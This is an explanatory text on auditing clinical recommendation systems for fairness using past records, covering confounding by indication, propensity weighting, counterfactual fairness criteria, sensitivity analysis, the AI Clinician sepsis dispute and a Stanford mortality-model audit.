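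To use cohort-based evaluation as a fairness audit, the auditor would calculate the scores separately for each patient group. However, comparing the groups' average scores can be very misleading.

Suppose that 85% of past patients in group 0 and 70% in group 1 had a good outcome. A system that copies every prescription scores 0.85 in group 0 and 0.70 in group 1. This gap of 0.15 already existed in the past success rates. Patients in group 1 may have been sicker, received worse treatment or started at HbA1c values that made the success rule harder to meet.

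A developer could also close the gap without helping anyone. By the formula above, a system with no knowledge of what works would score 0.70 in group 0 if it lowered the prescribed treatment to an average position of about 2.3 out of seven. Both groups would then score 0.70, but only because the recommendations for group 0 had become less like treatments that usually worked.

Part of the remedy is to compare each group's score with the score of a perfect copy in the same group. If a system scores 0.75 in both groups, it is 0.10 below the copy in group 0 and 0.05 above it in group 1. The result for group 1 is good evidence that the system can tell treatments that worked from treatments that failed, because imitation alone could not produce it. The result for group 0 is less clear, because a system can score below the copy either by being wrong or by recommending better treatments that nobody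 tried.

The auditor should also make the two-by-two table for each group. In this invented example, the success rates are again 85% and 70%.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Matched, good outcome | 68 | 48 |
| Matched, bad outcome | 12 | 12 |
| Did not match, good outcome | 17 | 22 |
| Did not match, bad outcome | 3 | 18 |
| Precision | 85% | 80% |
| Recall | 80% | 69% |
| Accuracy | 71% | 66% |
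| Relative risk | 1.00 | 1.45 |
| Odds ratio | 1.00 | 3.27 |

In group 1, the success rate was 80% among patients whose treatment matched the system's recommendation and 55% among the rest. In group 0, it was the same with or without a match. If the patients with and without a match were otherwise comparable, the system's advice would be more useful for group 1. An auditor who used precision, recall and accuracy might conclude that the system serves group 1 less well, because all three are higher in group 0.

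The table also shows that twice as many patients in group 1 got a treatment other than the recommended one, and that they did worse than those whose treatment matched. Clinicians may have had good reasons for those choices, or the better treatment may have been harder for these patients to get. Either way, the auditor should not blame the recommender for a low match rate in records that predate it.

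With 100 patients per group, these numbers are imprecise. The 95% confidence intervals for the relative risks overlap, running from about 0.8 to 1.2 in group 0 and from 1.1 to 2.0 in group 1. A hospital's smallest groups would usually have fewer than 100 patients.

The large number of possible examinations would cause another difficulty for the rank score. At Schlör and Hotho's hospital, which has about 2,000, a system that ranked a useful examination twentieth would still score 0.99 for it, although few physicians would read that far down the list. The auditor could compare only examinations that are reasonable for the patient's complaint, or count only the top few suggestions. The calculation would omit patients whom nobody examined unless "no examination" were one of the options and the hospital knew how those patients fared.

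### Tools that show clinicians similar patients

Some systems advise clinicians by finding records of similar patients and showing how those patients fared after each treatment. *Bringing cohort studies to the bedside* traces the idea to the 1970s, when clinicians at US veterans' hospitals built an electronic library of 678 lung cancer patients to estimate the prognosis of new patients. In 2011, Stanford clinicians searched their hospital's records to help decide whether to give a 13-year-old girl with lupus and kidney disease drugs to prevent blood clots. Others later proposed a "green button" in the record system that would let any clinician run such a search during a visit.

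As the paper describes it, the button's software would first look for past patients who match the new one exactly. If there are too few, it would relax one characteristic at a time, for example by including women as well as men, until the group is large enough for a reliable comparison. One suggestion is to relax whichever characteristic has the least effect on outcomes. This is practical, but it could disadvantage small groups, because a characteristic that matters greatly for a few patients may have little effect on average. The software might then drop it early and compare those patients with people who respond differently to treatment.

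Ng, Kartoun and colleagues (2021), in *Personalized treatment options for chronic diseases using precision cohort analytics*, built an automated system for three conditions. They used records from a health care provider in eastern Massachusetts with about 2.5 million patients, and looked for "decision points", visits at which a patient's condition was not under control. For each decision point, the system keeps only past ones with the same key characteristics, such as current drugs and age band. It then selects the most similar of these and compares how often the condition came under control with each treatment change and with no change. For one hypertension patient, the first step reduced about 733,000 decision points to 130,000, and the second reduced those to 15,000.

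| Condition | Patients | Decision points | Share with a significantly better option than no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertension | 157,942 | 733,300 | 75% |
| Type 2 diabetes | 24,373 | 171,203 | 74% |
| High blood lipids | 63,510 | 561,971 | 85% |

At most decision points, clinicians had not changed the drugs (81% for hypertension, 85% for diabetes and 94% for lipids). These results suggest that many patients could have been treated better, but the records did not include doses, so a higher dose of the same drug counted as no change. For hypertension, the comparison may also favour changing drugs. The researchers used the first blood pressure reading at least 14 days after a change, but accepted readings as early as the next day if the drugs stayed the same, which left less time for blood pressure to fall. Primary care physicians used the hypertension and diabetes versions in a pilot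 study, but Ng and colleagues acknowledge that the effect on patients' health still needs prospective evaluation.

Ng and colleagues report one result by race, which is that only 70% of decision points for Black patients taking no hypertension drugs had a significantly better option than staying off them. They infer that hypertension may be harder to control in Black patients, but the size of the group could also explain the result. The system treats race as a key characteristic for hypertension, so it compares Black patients only with one another, and a smaller group makes it harder to reach statistical significance. If a drug raises the share of patients under control from 50% to 60%, the difference is clearly significant with 1,000 patients on the drug and 1,000 off it, but not with 100 of each. An auditor should compare the estimated benefits and their uncertainty between groups, not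 just the share of significant results.

The same tool could also help audit past care. For each group, an auditor could count the visits at which clinicians made no change even though similar patients had done better with one. The auditor would need to check that the groups had equally complete records, because the system excludes any decision point with a missing value.

A recent proposal would build such comparisons into large models trained on health records. Zheng (2026), in *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records*, suggests that a model should return a defined group of similar patients and their outcomes along with, or instead of, a single risk score. A clinician could then inspect the group and change its definition, for instance by keeping only patients with severe kidney disease. Zheng proposes testing such models on several properties besides accuracy:

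- **Coverage:** Can the model find a large enough and coherent group of similar patients for everyone, or decline to answer if it can't?
- **Calibration:** Do the predicted probabilities match the outcome rates within each group of similar patients?
- **Stability:** Does a trivial change in the record, such as admission a day later, leave the patient in a medically sensible group?
- **Actionability:** Does the information change what clinicians decide?

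Zheng also hypothesizes that predictions will be less well calibrated for patients with few similar predecessors, but this has not yet been tested. If it is correct, coverage (the share of patients who get a prediction) is a fairness issue. Suppose a model declines to answer for 5% of patients in group 0 and 30% in group 1 because it finds too few similar patients. Its remaining predictions may be equally well calibrated in both groups, but auditing only those would not show that patients in group 1 were six times as likely to get no advice. The auditor should therefore report coverage for each group before comparing calibration.

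None of these works uses its cohort method for a fairness audit. Ng and colleagues' result for Black patients is a by-product of grouping patients by the characteristics in treatment guidelines, and Zheng discusses bias in health records without measuring it. Panigutti and colleagues used FairLens to compare patient groups, but they scored predictions against recorded diagnoses rather than outcomes. An auditor who combined a cohort method with this kind of group comparison would be among the first to do so, and should test the combination on simulated patients, whose outcomes under every treatment are known, before relying on it for real patients.

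## Correcting for the reasons patients were treated differently

Cohort-based evaluation does not account for why some past patients got the recommended treatment and others did not. Often the main reason was how ill they were. Illness also affects how patients fare, so a treatment can look good or bad because of who received it. This problem, called confounding by indication, can make a system look unfair even when its advice has the same effect in every group.

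### A disparity made by case mix

Suppose the recommended treatment has no effect. Mild cases do well 90% of the time and severe cases 50% of the time, whichever treatment they get. These numbers are invented.

| | Group 0, recommended treatment | Group 0, other treatment | Group 1, recommended treatment | Group 1, other treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 80 | 50 | 50 | 80 |
| Severe cases | 20 | 50 | 50 | 20 |
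| Good outcomes | 82 | 70 | 70 | 82 |

In group 0, 82% of patients did well on the recommended treatment and 70% on other treatments, a relative risk of 1.17. In group 1 the percentages were reversed, a relative risk of 0.85. An auditor would report that the system's advice helps group 0 and harms group 1, although it has no effect on either.

In group 0, clinicians gave the treatment mainly to mild cases. In group 1, they gave it to as many severe cases as mild ones and chose other treatments mainly for mild cases. That could happen if, for example, patients in group 1 could get an expensive drug only after cheaper ones had failed. Each group has 130 mild and 70 severe cases, so comparing the groups' overall severity would not reveal this difference. The difference affects the rank score and all five metrics of cohort-based evaluation, because they use the same unadjusted outcomes.

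### What a valid comparison requires

In the formulas that follow, *T* is 1 if a patient got the recommended treatment and 0 if not, and *Y* is 1 if the patient did well. A patient's potential outcomes are *Y*¹ with the recommended treatment and *Y*⁰ without it. Since the hospital sees only one of them, nobody can calculate the effect for an individual, *Y*¹ − *Y*⁰, but under certain conditions an auditor can estimate the average effect among patients with characteristics *x*:

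τ(*x*) = E[*Y*¹ − *Y*⁰ | *X* = *x*]

In the example, τ is zero for both mild and severe cases. *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations* (Gutman, Sheiba and colleagues, 2025) sets out the conditions for developers of treatment recommenders, and an auditor needs the same conditions.

The records must contain every confounder, meaning everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. No statistical test can confirm this, so the auditor has to ask clinicians what they consider when choosing a treatment. Fixing the exact moment of the decision helps, because information that arrived later cannot have influenced it. If a confounder is missing, a proxy may be enough. For patients with heart failure, Gutman and colleagues suggest two routine blood values as proxies for congestion. The auditor should not adjust for anything that happened after treatment began, since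 that may be part of the treatment's effect.

Correction also requires overlap, meaning that every kind of patient had some chance of getting each option. Clear guidelines tend to eliminate overlap because clinicians who follow them treat all patients of a certain kind the same way.

Finally, the treatment must be well defined. "Other treatment" might mean a similar drug in group 0 and no drug in group 1, and the two relative risks would then measure different effects. One patient's treatment must also not affect another's outcome. This condition fails if scanning one patient delays the next patient's scan.

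Gutman and colleagues therefore recommend analysing a single decision with few options. Schlör and Hotho describe a hospital with 2,000 possible examinations. An auditor there would have to pick out individual decisions like whether to order an X-ray or a CT for a sore wrist after a fall.

### Matching, weighting and doubly robust estimation

The simplest correction is to match patients who got the recommended treatment with similar patients who did not. In group 0, this gives 50 pairs of mild cases and 20 pairs of severe ones. On average, 55 of the 70 patients who got the recommended treatment do well, as do 55 of the 70 who did not, so the relative risk is 1.00. Matching is easy to explain to clinicians, but here it discards 60 of the 200 patients in the group. If patients were matched on twenty characteristics instead of severity alone, few would have an exact match.

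Inverse propensity weighting keeps everyone. The propensity score *e*(*X*) is the estimated probability that a patient with characteristics *X* gets the recommended treatment. A patient who got it despite a low probability stands in for many similar patients who did not, and so counts for more:

success rate if everyone got it = (1/*n*) × sum of [*T* × *Y* / *e*(*X*)]

success rate if nobody got it = (1/*n*) × sum of [(1 − *T*) × *Y* / (1 − *e*(*X*))]

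In group 0, 80 of 130 mild cases and 20 of 70 severe cases got the recommended treatment. Each treated mild case therefore counts 130/80 = 1.625 times and each treated severe case 70/20 = 3.5 times. Among them, 72 mild and 10 severe cases did well:

(72 × 1.625 + 10 × 3.5) / 200 = 76%

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted relative risk | 1.17 | 0.85 |
| Weighted success rate, recommended treatment | 76% | 76% |
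| Weighted success rate, other treatment | 76% | 76% |
| Weighted relative risk | 1.00 | 1.00 |

This works only if the auditor estimates the propensity score separately for each group, or at least lets the effect of severity on treatment differ between them. With the groups combined, 130 of 260 mild cases and 70 of 140 severe cases got the treatment, so the propensity score is 0.5 for everyone. All the weights are equal, and the false disparity remains unchanged.

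The weights can include information the recommender will never have. *Using Propensity Scores to Develop and Evaluate Treatment Rules with Observational Data* (Roth and Simon, 2019) gives the example of a prognosis rating that only one hospital uses. If the rating influenced treatment there, an analysis of that hospital's records has to account for it, even though a treatment rule for other hospitals cannot use it.

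A third method, doubly robust estimation, adds a model of the outcome. Let *m*(*X*) be the predicted success rate with the recommended treatment. The estimate is the average over all patients of

*m*(*X*) + *T* × (*Y* − *m*(*X*)) / *e*(*X*)

The second term uses the treated patients to correct errors in the prediction. Suppose the outcome model for group 0 ignores severity and predicts 82% for everyone. With the right propensity scores, the correction is −6 points and the estimate is again 76%. If the outcome model is right but the auditor wrongly gives everyone a propensity score of 0.5, the corrections cancel out and the estimate is still 76%. If she makes both mistakes, the estimate is the confounded 82%. The method therefore needs at least one of the two models to be right, and none of these three methods can adjust for an unrecorded confounder.

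### When one group almost never got the treatment

Suppose only one of the 70 severe cases in group 1 got the recommended treatment. That patient has a weight of 70. If the mild cases have their usual success rate, the estimate for the group is 93.5% if this patient did well and 58.5% if not, compared with a true figure of 76%.

If none of the 70 severe cases got the treatment, the formula gives 58.5%, as though they had all done badly. Many analysts rescale the weights to add up to the number of patients, but that would give 90%, which leaves out the severe cases. A doubly robust estimate would depend entirely on how the outcome model extrapolates from mild cases to severe ones.

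Gutman and colleagues advise developers to plot the propensity scores of treated and untreated patients and to withhold recommendations where the scores are close to 0 or 1. A propensity model that predicts treatment perfectly is a problem because it suggests that no two comparable patients got different treatments. Gutman and colleagues also suggest checking whether vulnerable groups have more extreme scores than other patients.

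An auditor should report how many patients in each group she had to leave out for this reason. If clinicians never gave the treatment to severe cases in group 1, this may be the most complete undertreatment in the hospital, but she cannot tell from the records whether those patients would have benefited. She should report that she could not assess the recommendation for them, which is different from finding no disparity.

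### The dispute over the AI Clinician

The best-known argument about scoring recommendations with past outcomes concerns sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Clinicians treat the low blood pressure it causes with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that narrow blood vessels), but they disagree about how much of each to give.

In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) trained a system on intensive care records to choose doses. They used reinforcement learning, in which software learns which sequences of decisions lead to the best final result. The system assigned a patient's condition in each four-hour period to one of 750 states and chose among 25 combinations of doses. The researchers reported that its choices had a higher estimated value than the clinicians'. In a separate set of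 patients, mortality was lowest where the doses clinicians gave matched the system's.

Five months earlier, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues had shown in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) why the finding about matching doses is weak evidence. Three of the AI Clinician's developers co-wrote the paper. The team trained its own sepsis system on a cohort of 19,275 patients and plotted mortality against the gap between recommended and actual doses. Mortality was lowest where the gap was zero. But the team got similar curves for a system that recommended random doses and for one that never recommended treatment, and for vasopressors the three curves were indistinguishable.

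The explanation is confounding by indication. Sicker patients get higher doses and die more often, so mortality rises with the dose. Most doses the systems could recommend were tiny compared with the highest doses clinicians gave, so a large gap between the recommended dose and the dose given mostly meant that the patient had received a large dose.

Estimating a system's value by weighting has a different weakness when treatment involves many decisions. In the version that Gottesman and colleagues describe, a patient's weight is a product over all decisions:

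weight = product of [probability that the system chooses the dose given / probability that clinicians choose it]

If the system recommends a single dose at each decision, one disagreement makes the product, and therefore the patient's weight, zero. An average stay had 13 four-hour periods, so if clinicians had a 50% chance of agreeing with the system each time, only one patient in 8,192 would keep any weight. In the test data of 3,855 patients, an average of 25 had a weight above zero, and their stays averaged only 3.7 periods. Never treating anyone appeared to be the best policy by one of these estimates, because the only patients left had needed no treatment.

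Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noticed a similar anomaly in the AI Clinician paper, where giving no drugs scored higher than the clinicians' treatment in most of the 500 runs. They argued that the system could avoid being penalized for deaths by disagreeing with clinicians about the most difficult patients, who then had almost no weight in its score. They also rebuilt the system with data from 5,366 patients, and their version recommended no treatment for one patient whose blood pressure stayed dangerously low for hours.

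In a reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) objected that the rebuilt system differed from theirs, as it used only patients who had received both kinds of drug. They added that one patient proves little. They agreed that the weighting keeps only the healthiest patients when it scores a no-drug policy, but denied that this explains their system's score, since the system recommended more vasopressors than clinicians gave on average. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of past decisions had matched its recommendation. They also said the system was far from ready for clinical use.

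The objections to the rebuilt system are fair, but a matching rate of 5% at each decision is still low when the score depends on a long series of matches, and a higher average dose doesn't show that the sickest patients kept their weight in the score. The reply concedes that where the system and the clinicians disagree, the data reveal little about who was right. An auditor checking whether a system serves one group worse is usually interested in those disagreements.

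### Sepsis systems since 2025

Part of this problem is still unsolved. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) argues that the usual scores for sepsis systems still reward imitating clinicians, even in habits that do not help the patient. It proposes changing a patient's physiological values in a controlled way and checking the system's response against clinical guidelines. Missing data are another obstacle. The survey *Beyond Prediction* (2025) reports that when researchers tested whether the AI Clinician could work in emergency departments, fewer than 1% of patients had complete data by the sixth hour.

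Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, evaluated a different system, which estimates mortality under twelve treatment plans from data on similar past patients. They scored it on 6,928 patients with a weighting method like the one used for the AI Clinician. Overall, its recommendations had a higher estimated value than the clinicians' decisions (a difference of 2.97, p = 0.003). For patients with abnormal values in several organ systems, the clinicians' decisions had the higher estimated value, by 2.98. That difference alone is compatible with no difference, but the system's performance relative to clinicians was significantly worse for these patients than for everyone else (p = 0.026).

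This weakness did not show up in the overall score, and a weakness for a patient group defined by age or sex could be missed in the same way. The subgroup estimates depend on the same kind of weighting that drew criticism in 2018, so they may also be unreliable.

The researchers then randomly assigned 228 critical care physicians to one of three forms of advice on six difficult written cases. Experts had rated every possible decision in advance. Physicians who saw a single recommended treatment chose an optimal one in 56.3% of decisions, compared with 47.1% for physicians without advice, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). If they had always followed the recommendation, they would have chosen an optimal treatment in only 31.8% of decisions. Many had used poor advice as a starting point and moved to a better neighbouring dose. An audit of the recommendations alone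 would therefore have greatly underestimated the quality of the physicians' decisions, though the experiment measured expert ratings rather than patients' outcomes.

### When successful treatment hides risk

Confounding can also distort the error rates that many fairness audits compare. Suppose a surgeon prescribes a blood thinner to a woman at high risk of a blood clot after hip surgery. If she doesn't get a clot, she looks just like a patient in the records who was never at risk.

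Suppose each of two groups has 200 patients, 100 of whom would get a clot without the drug. The drug always prevents the clot. Clinicians gave it to 80 of these 100 patients in group 0 but only 40 in group 1, and to nobody else. A perfect model flags exactly the patients who would get a clot without the drug.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the model | 100 | 100 |
| Flagged, treated, no clot | 80 | 40 |
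| Flagged, untreated, clot | 20 | 60 |
| Positive predictive value from recorded clots | 20% | 60% |
| False positive rate from recorded clots | 44% | 29% |
| Positive predictive value from clots without treatment | 100% | 100% |
| False positive rate from clots without treatment | 0% | 0% |

An auditor who used recorded clots would find the model unfair to group 0, because most flags in that group would appear to be false alarms. A developer who retrained the model on recorded clots would get one that rates these patients as low risk. Clinicians who trusted the new model would then stop giving the drug to the patients the drug had protected.

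#### Counterfactual error rates

Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, propose replacing the recorded outcome with *Y*⁰, the outcome without treatment. (*Y* now stands for the bad outcome, as in their paper, and *R* is 1 if the model flags the patient.) The two counterfactual error rates are

false positive rate = P(*R* = 1 | *Y*⁰ = 0)

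false negative rate = P(*R* = 0 | *Y*⁰ = 1)

Counterfactual equalised odds requires both rates to be the same in every group. The woman with the blood thinner has *Y*⁰ = 1, so flagging her counts as correct. The auditor can estimate these rates with the doubly robust method, which uses untreated patients to estimate what would have happened to similar treated patients without treatment. The method requires that the confounders were measured and that every patient had some chance of going untreated.

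Coston and colleagues used simulated data to show that the usual correction, equalising error rates on recorded outcomes, can do harm. Treatment reduced the risk of a bad outcome by 90% in both groups, but 71% of one group received it and only 40% of the other. The original model had a counterfactual false negative rate of 0.50 in each group (they averaged the model's scores instead of counting yes-or-no flags). After they adjusted the scores, this rate rose to 0.58 for the group treated more often and 0.64 for the group that clinicians had already undertreated.

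They also used more than 30,000 calls to a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania, where staff decide whether to investigate a family. An investigation can prevent later calls, so families who got help looked low-risk. If staff investigated half of the calls, as they did then, a model trained on recorded outcomes would have dismissed nearly half of the cases in which social workers later removed the child from the home. A model that predicted the risk if a family was not investigated would have caught 73% of those cases. This is encouraging, but removing a child is itself a decision by social workers, so the check partly measures agreement with them.

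*An intersectional framework for counterfactual fairness in risk prediction* (2022) extends these error rates to combinations of characteristics, to cover people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once. It also points out that the doubly robust estimate of an error rate can fall below 0 or above 1. An auditor should treat such a result as a warning that she has too little data for that group.

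#### Principal fairness

Risk without treatment is only half of what matters. Two patients may both be certain to get a clot without the drug, but it may protect only one of them. Imai and Jiang (2020), in *Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making*, therefore sort people by both potential outcomes. In the clot example, the four types (principal strata) are patients whom the drug protects, patients who get a clot either way, patients who never get one, and patients who get one only because of the drug. A decision is fair if people of the same type have the same chance of treatment in every group:

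P(*T* = 1 | *Y*⁰, *Y*¹, *A*) = P(*T* = 1 | *Y*⁰, *Y*¹)

Under this criterion, clinicians treated group 1 unfairly because they gave the drug to 40% of the patients it would protect, compared with 80% in group 0. A system that recommended the drug for every patient the model flagged would be fair.

Decisions can meet principal fairness but fail counterfactual equalised odds. Imai and Jiang give the example of a judge who detains or releases people before trial. In both groups, the judge detains 80% of those who would commit a crime whether detained or released, and 50% of those who would do so only if released. These decisions meet principal fairness. But among everyone who would commit a crime if released, a larger share of the first group would do so even if detained. The judge therefore detains 66% of these people in the first group and 62% in the second, which violates counterfactual equalised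 odds.

Principal fairness compares treatment across groups but does not test whether the right patients are treated. In the same example, a hospital could satisfy it while treating 80% of the patients who cannot benefit and only 50% of those who can, as long as it did so in every group.

Nobody can observe a patient's type, so Imai and Jiang add the assumption that treatment never makes the outcome worse for anyone. Together with measured confounders and overlap, this is enough to estimate the share of protectable patients who were treated in each group:

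(risk if nobody were treated − observed risk) / (risk if nobody were treated − risk if everyone were treated)

In the clot example, half of the patients would get a clot if nobody had the drug, and none would if everyone did. The observed risks are 10% in group 0 and 30% in group 1, so the formula gives 80% for group 0 and 40% for group 1. The added assumption is plausible for clots but would be wrong for deaths, because blood thinners can cause fatal bleeding.

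#### Comparing patients with the same expected benefit

An auditor can avoid that assumption by comparing treatment rates among patients with the same expected benefit, which is the risk without treatment minus the risk with it. This tests for equal care for equal need, with need defined as expected benefit. In the clot example, the woman's expected benefit is as high as it could be, so a system that recommended the drug for patients like her in one group but not in another would fail the test.

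An average benefit can hide harm to some patients. A drug that saves 30 of 100 similar patients and kills 10 has the same average benefit as one that saves 20 and kills nobody. Even a perfect trial that recorded only deaths couldn't distinguish the two.

The benefit criterion also does not require equal total gains across groups. If more patients in group 0 can benefit, giving the same care to patients who would benefit equally will produce larger total gains in that group. Estimates of benefit are uncertain in small groups, and Zhao (2026) warns in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that equal estimates are not evidence of equal effects when the estimates are noisy.

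### Dealing with confounders that nobody recorded

All of these estimates fail if clinicians acted on something that is missing from the records. An auditor can calculate how much that could matter, or look for data in which chance determined the treatment. (Variation between hospital shifts can sometimes serve as a natural experiment of this kind.)

#### Sensitivity analysis

A sensitivity analysis asks how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain the result. For a relative risk above 1, a common measure is the E-value:

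E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

Suppose the auditor in the first example had no data on severity. The relative risk of 1.17 in group 0 gives an E-value of 1.62. A hidden factor could explain the apparent benefit if it were 1.62 times as common among treated patients as among untreated ones and made a good outcome 1.62 times as likely. A weaker link with treatment would need a stronger link with the outcome. In the example, mild disease was 1.6 times as common among treated patients and made a good outcome 1.8 times as likely, which is enough to explain the benefit. For group 1, the inverse of the relative risk of 0.85 gives the same E-value. The auditor should also allow for a hidden factor that works in opposite directions in the two groups, as severity does here.

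The calculation takes almost no effort, but it doesn't correct the estimate, and clinicians must still judge whether a confounder of that strength is plausible. A larger sample would reduce random error but not confounding. Gutman and colleagues suggest making no recommendation when the range of plausible effects includes both benefit and harm.

A high E-value can also be falsely reassuring. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026) used a South Korean registry to train systems to choose drugs that prevent clots after a stroke. In 44,894 patients, one system appeared to beat physicians by 0.0101 on the study's outcome score (p = 0.0002), with an approximate E-value of 18. But the score depended on patients' disability after three months, much of which reflected how severe the stroke had been. When Rhee subtracted the outcome predicted from each patient's condition at admission,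 the advantage fell to 0.0025 and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.29).

Subtracting something fixed before treatment should lower the scores of the system and the physicians equally and leave the difference between them unchanged. The difference shrank, which suggests that part of it reflected less severe strokes rather than better treatment. In the same step, Rhee also changed how the score counted deaths, so stroke severity may not explain the whole drop. The analysis of disability after one year is a cleaner test, and there the advantage disappeared (from 0.0133 to −0.0004). An E-value concerns hidden confounders, so it could not detect that the method had adjusted badly for a recorded one. Subtracting the predicted outcome is a useful extra check, though Rhee estimates that it can also remove about a quarter of a real effect.

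#### Trial data

In a randomised trial, chance decides which treatment each patient gets, and therefore whether it matches a system's recommendation. This makes it valid to compare the outcomes of patients whose treatment matched the recommendation with those of patients whose treatment did not, as cohort-based evaluation does.

Unnikrishnan, Puga and colleagues (2024), in *Training and Validating a Treatment Recommender with Partial Verification Evidence*, applied this idea to tinnitus, a persistent ringing in the ears, using data from a European trial of ten single or combined treatments. They trained a recommender on three quarters of the patients. Among the rest, they compared improvement in those whose assigned treatment matched the recommendation with improvement in those whose treatment did not. They report that the system suggested treatments that improved the outcome.

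This method leaves few patients to analyze. Of 461 participants, 376 had a final score, and a quarter of those is 94. With ten options, only about nine of the 94 would get the recommended one by chance, far too few to divide into groups. The results could also be biased if patients who did badly were more likely to drop out. Using a trial in an audit of a hospital's own patients also requires assuming that treatment works the same way in both populations, which is doubtful for groups that the trial barely included.

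Combining a trial with hospital records can reduce these problems. Unnikrishnan and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Grolleau and colleagues, who built models from intensive care records and validated them on two randomised trials. Gutman and colleagues recommend comparing the average effect estimated from records with effects known from earlier research, and investigating any large difference.

An auditor could also use the trial to estimate the bias. In the first example, the treatment appears from the records to raise the success rate by 12 points in group 0 and lower it by 12 in group 1. If a trial with enough patients from both groups found no effect in either, those apparent effects would be entirely bias. She could then subtract each group's bias from the records-based estimate for patients too old for the trial. This assumes that clinicians' choices distorted the results as much for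 old patients as for younger ones, and she cannot confirm this with the trial.

#### Randomised rollout

The hospital can also randomise access to the system's advice, so that some clinicians or wards see the recommendations and others don't. The auditor then compares patients' outcomes within each group. Because access is random, hidden confounders should balance out. The comparison also includes the effects of what happens after a recommendation is made, such as physicians ignoring or improving the advice.

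*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) applies this design to a risk score for judges who decide whether to release people before trial. The method measures how much decisions differ between groups within each of Imai and Jiang's types, with and without the score. If the differences are smaller with the score, it made the decisions fairer. A hospital could test its clinicians' decisions in the same way, under the same assumptions about potential outcomes. Comparing patients' outcomes directly is simpler and relies only on the randomisation, not on those assumptions.

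The hospital would need about 1,050 patients with the advice and 1,050 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 76% to 81%. Detecting that the advice helps one group by five points more than another would take about four times as many patients, even if the groups were equally large.

Clinicians who see the advice for some patients may remember it when they treat the others, which would make the system look less effective than it is. Randomising whole wards avoids most of this problem, but it requires even more patients, since people on the same ward tend to have similar illnesses and the same staff.

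## Running the audit and checking it in live use

Few hospitals will randomise access to a system's advice without some evidence that it is safe, so most audits begin with past records. The order of the steps matters because an auditor who has already seen the results can usually find an outcome on which the system looks fair.

### The procedure in order

1. Name the decision the tool affects. A system that can recommend 2,000 examinations influences too many decisions for one audit. The auditor could start with patients who have a sore wrist after a fall, and ask whether they get an X-ray, a CT scan or no imaging. She should also note who sees the recommendation and when.
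2. State what should be equal. For example, patients with the same risk of a fracture should have the same chance of getting an examination that would find it.
3. Choose one main outcome and several checks. With six equally important outcomes, the hospital could emphasise whichever one looked best.
4. Fix the groups and the largest acceptable gap. Clinicians should help to set the gap, before anyone calculates a result.
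5. Test the label. The auditor checks how complete it is in each group, whether the ward or the insurer predicts it, and whether experts agree with it in a sample of cases. If it fails, she returns to step 3 while she still doesn't know which choice would favour the system.
6. Run the comparison. She reports the counts for every group and a confidence interval for every gap, and corrects for the reasons patients were treated differently.
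7. Report what she could not measure, such as how many patients in each group had no examination, no follow-up or no comparable patient who got a different treatment.

For the wrist patients, a good main outcome would be a missed fracture, meaning one found within six weeks after the hospital sent the patient home without diagnosing it. The auditor can count these among everyone who arrived with a sore wrist, including people who had no imaging. Recovery matters more to patients, but one scan affects it too little on average for it to be the main outcome. She can use recovery as a check, along with several of the other candidates.

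| Candidate outcome | Main threat | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the examination performed | The records repeat past undertesting | Experts review a sample from each group, including cases of agreement |
| Diagnostic yield | Equal yields can hide unequal thresholds for testing | Compare patients within narrow bands of predicted risk |
| Missed fracture found within six weeks | Some patients never return or go elsewhere | Phone a random sample, or use insurance claims |
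| Change of treatment after the examination | One group may have less access to specialists | Record findings and treatment changes separately |
| Recovery after three months | Patients lost to follow-up | Report the range of possible recovery rates |
| Time from request to examination | Biased urgency ratings, or a quicker but worse examination | Compare patients on vital signs, and record which examination they had |
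| Success when treatment matched the advice | Confounding by indication | Adjust for severity within each group, or randomise access to the advice |

### An audit at Stanford

*Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* (Lu, Sattler and colleagues, 2022) gives an unusually complete account of a real audit. Stanford's hospital wanted to identify patients whose clinicians should talk with them about their wishes for care near the end of life. It had two models that predict death within a year. The End-of-Life Index, from Epic, the maker of the hospital's record software, has 46 inputs. Stanford's own model has 13,189, including the tests and procedures that clinicians ordered over the past year.

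The auditors used clinicians' answers to the "surprise question" as the outcome instead of death, the obvious choice, because they would have had to wait at least a year for data on deaths. The question asked whether the clinician would be surprised if the patient died within a year, or within two years in primary care. If the clinician answered no, the patient got a positive label.

| Setting and model | Patients | Flagged | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | Positive labels per predicted death |
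|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary care, Epic | 338 | 9% | 37% | 83% | 4.1 |
| Cancer ward, Epic | 150 | 21% | 27% | 88% | 3.0 |
| Cancer ward, Stanford | 114 | 75% | 89% | 82% | 1.7 |
| General medicine, Epic | 305 | 11% | 20% | 76% | 2.5 |
| General medicine, Stanford | 225 | 38% | 69% | 80% | 1.5 |

These figures measure agreement with clinicians, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge. When a model flagged a patient, the clinician usually agreed that the patient's death would not be surprising. That agreement matters for a tool meant to prompt a conversation, since clinicians will soon ignore flags that make no sense to them.

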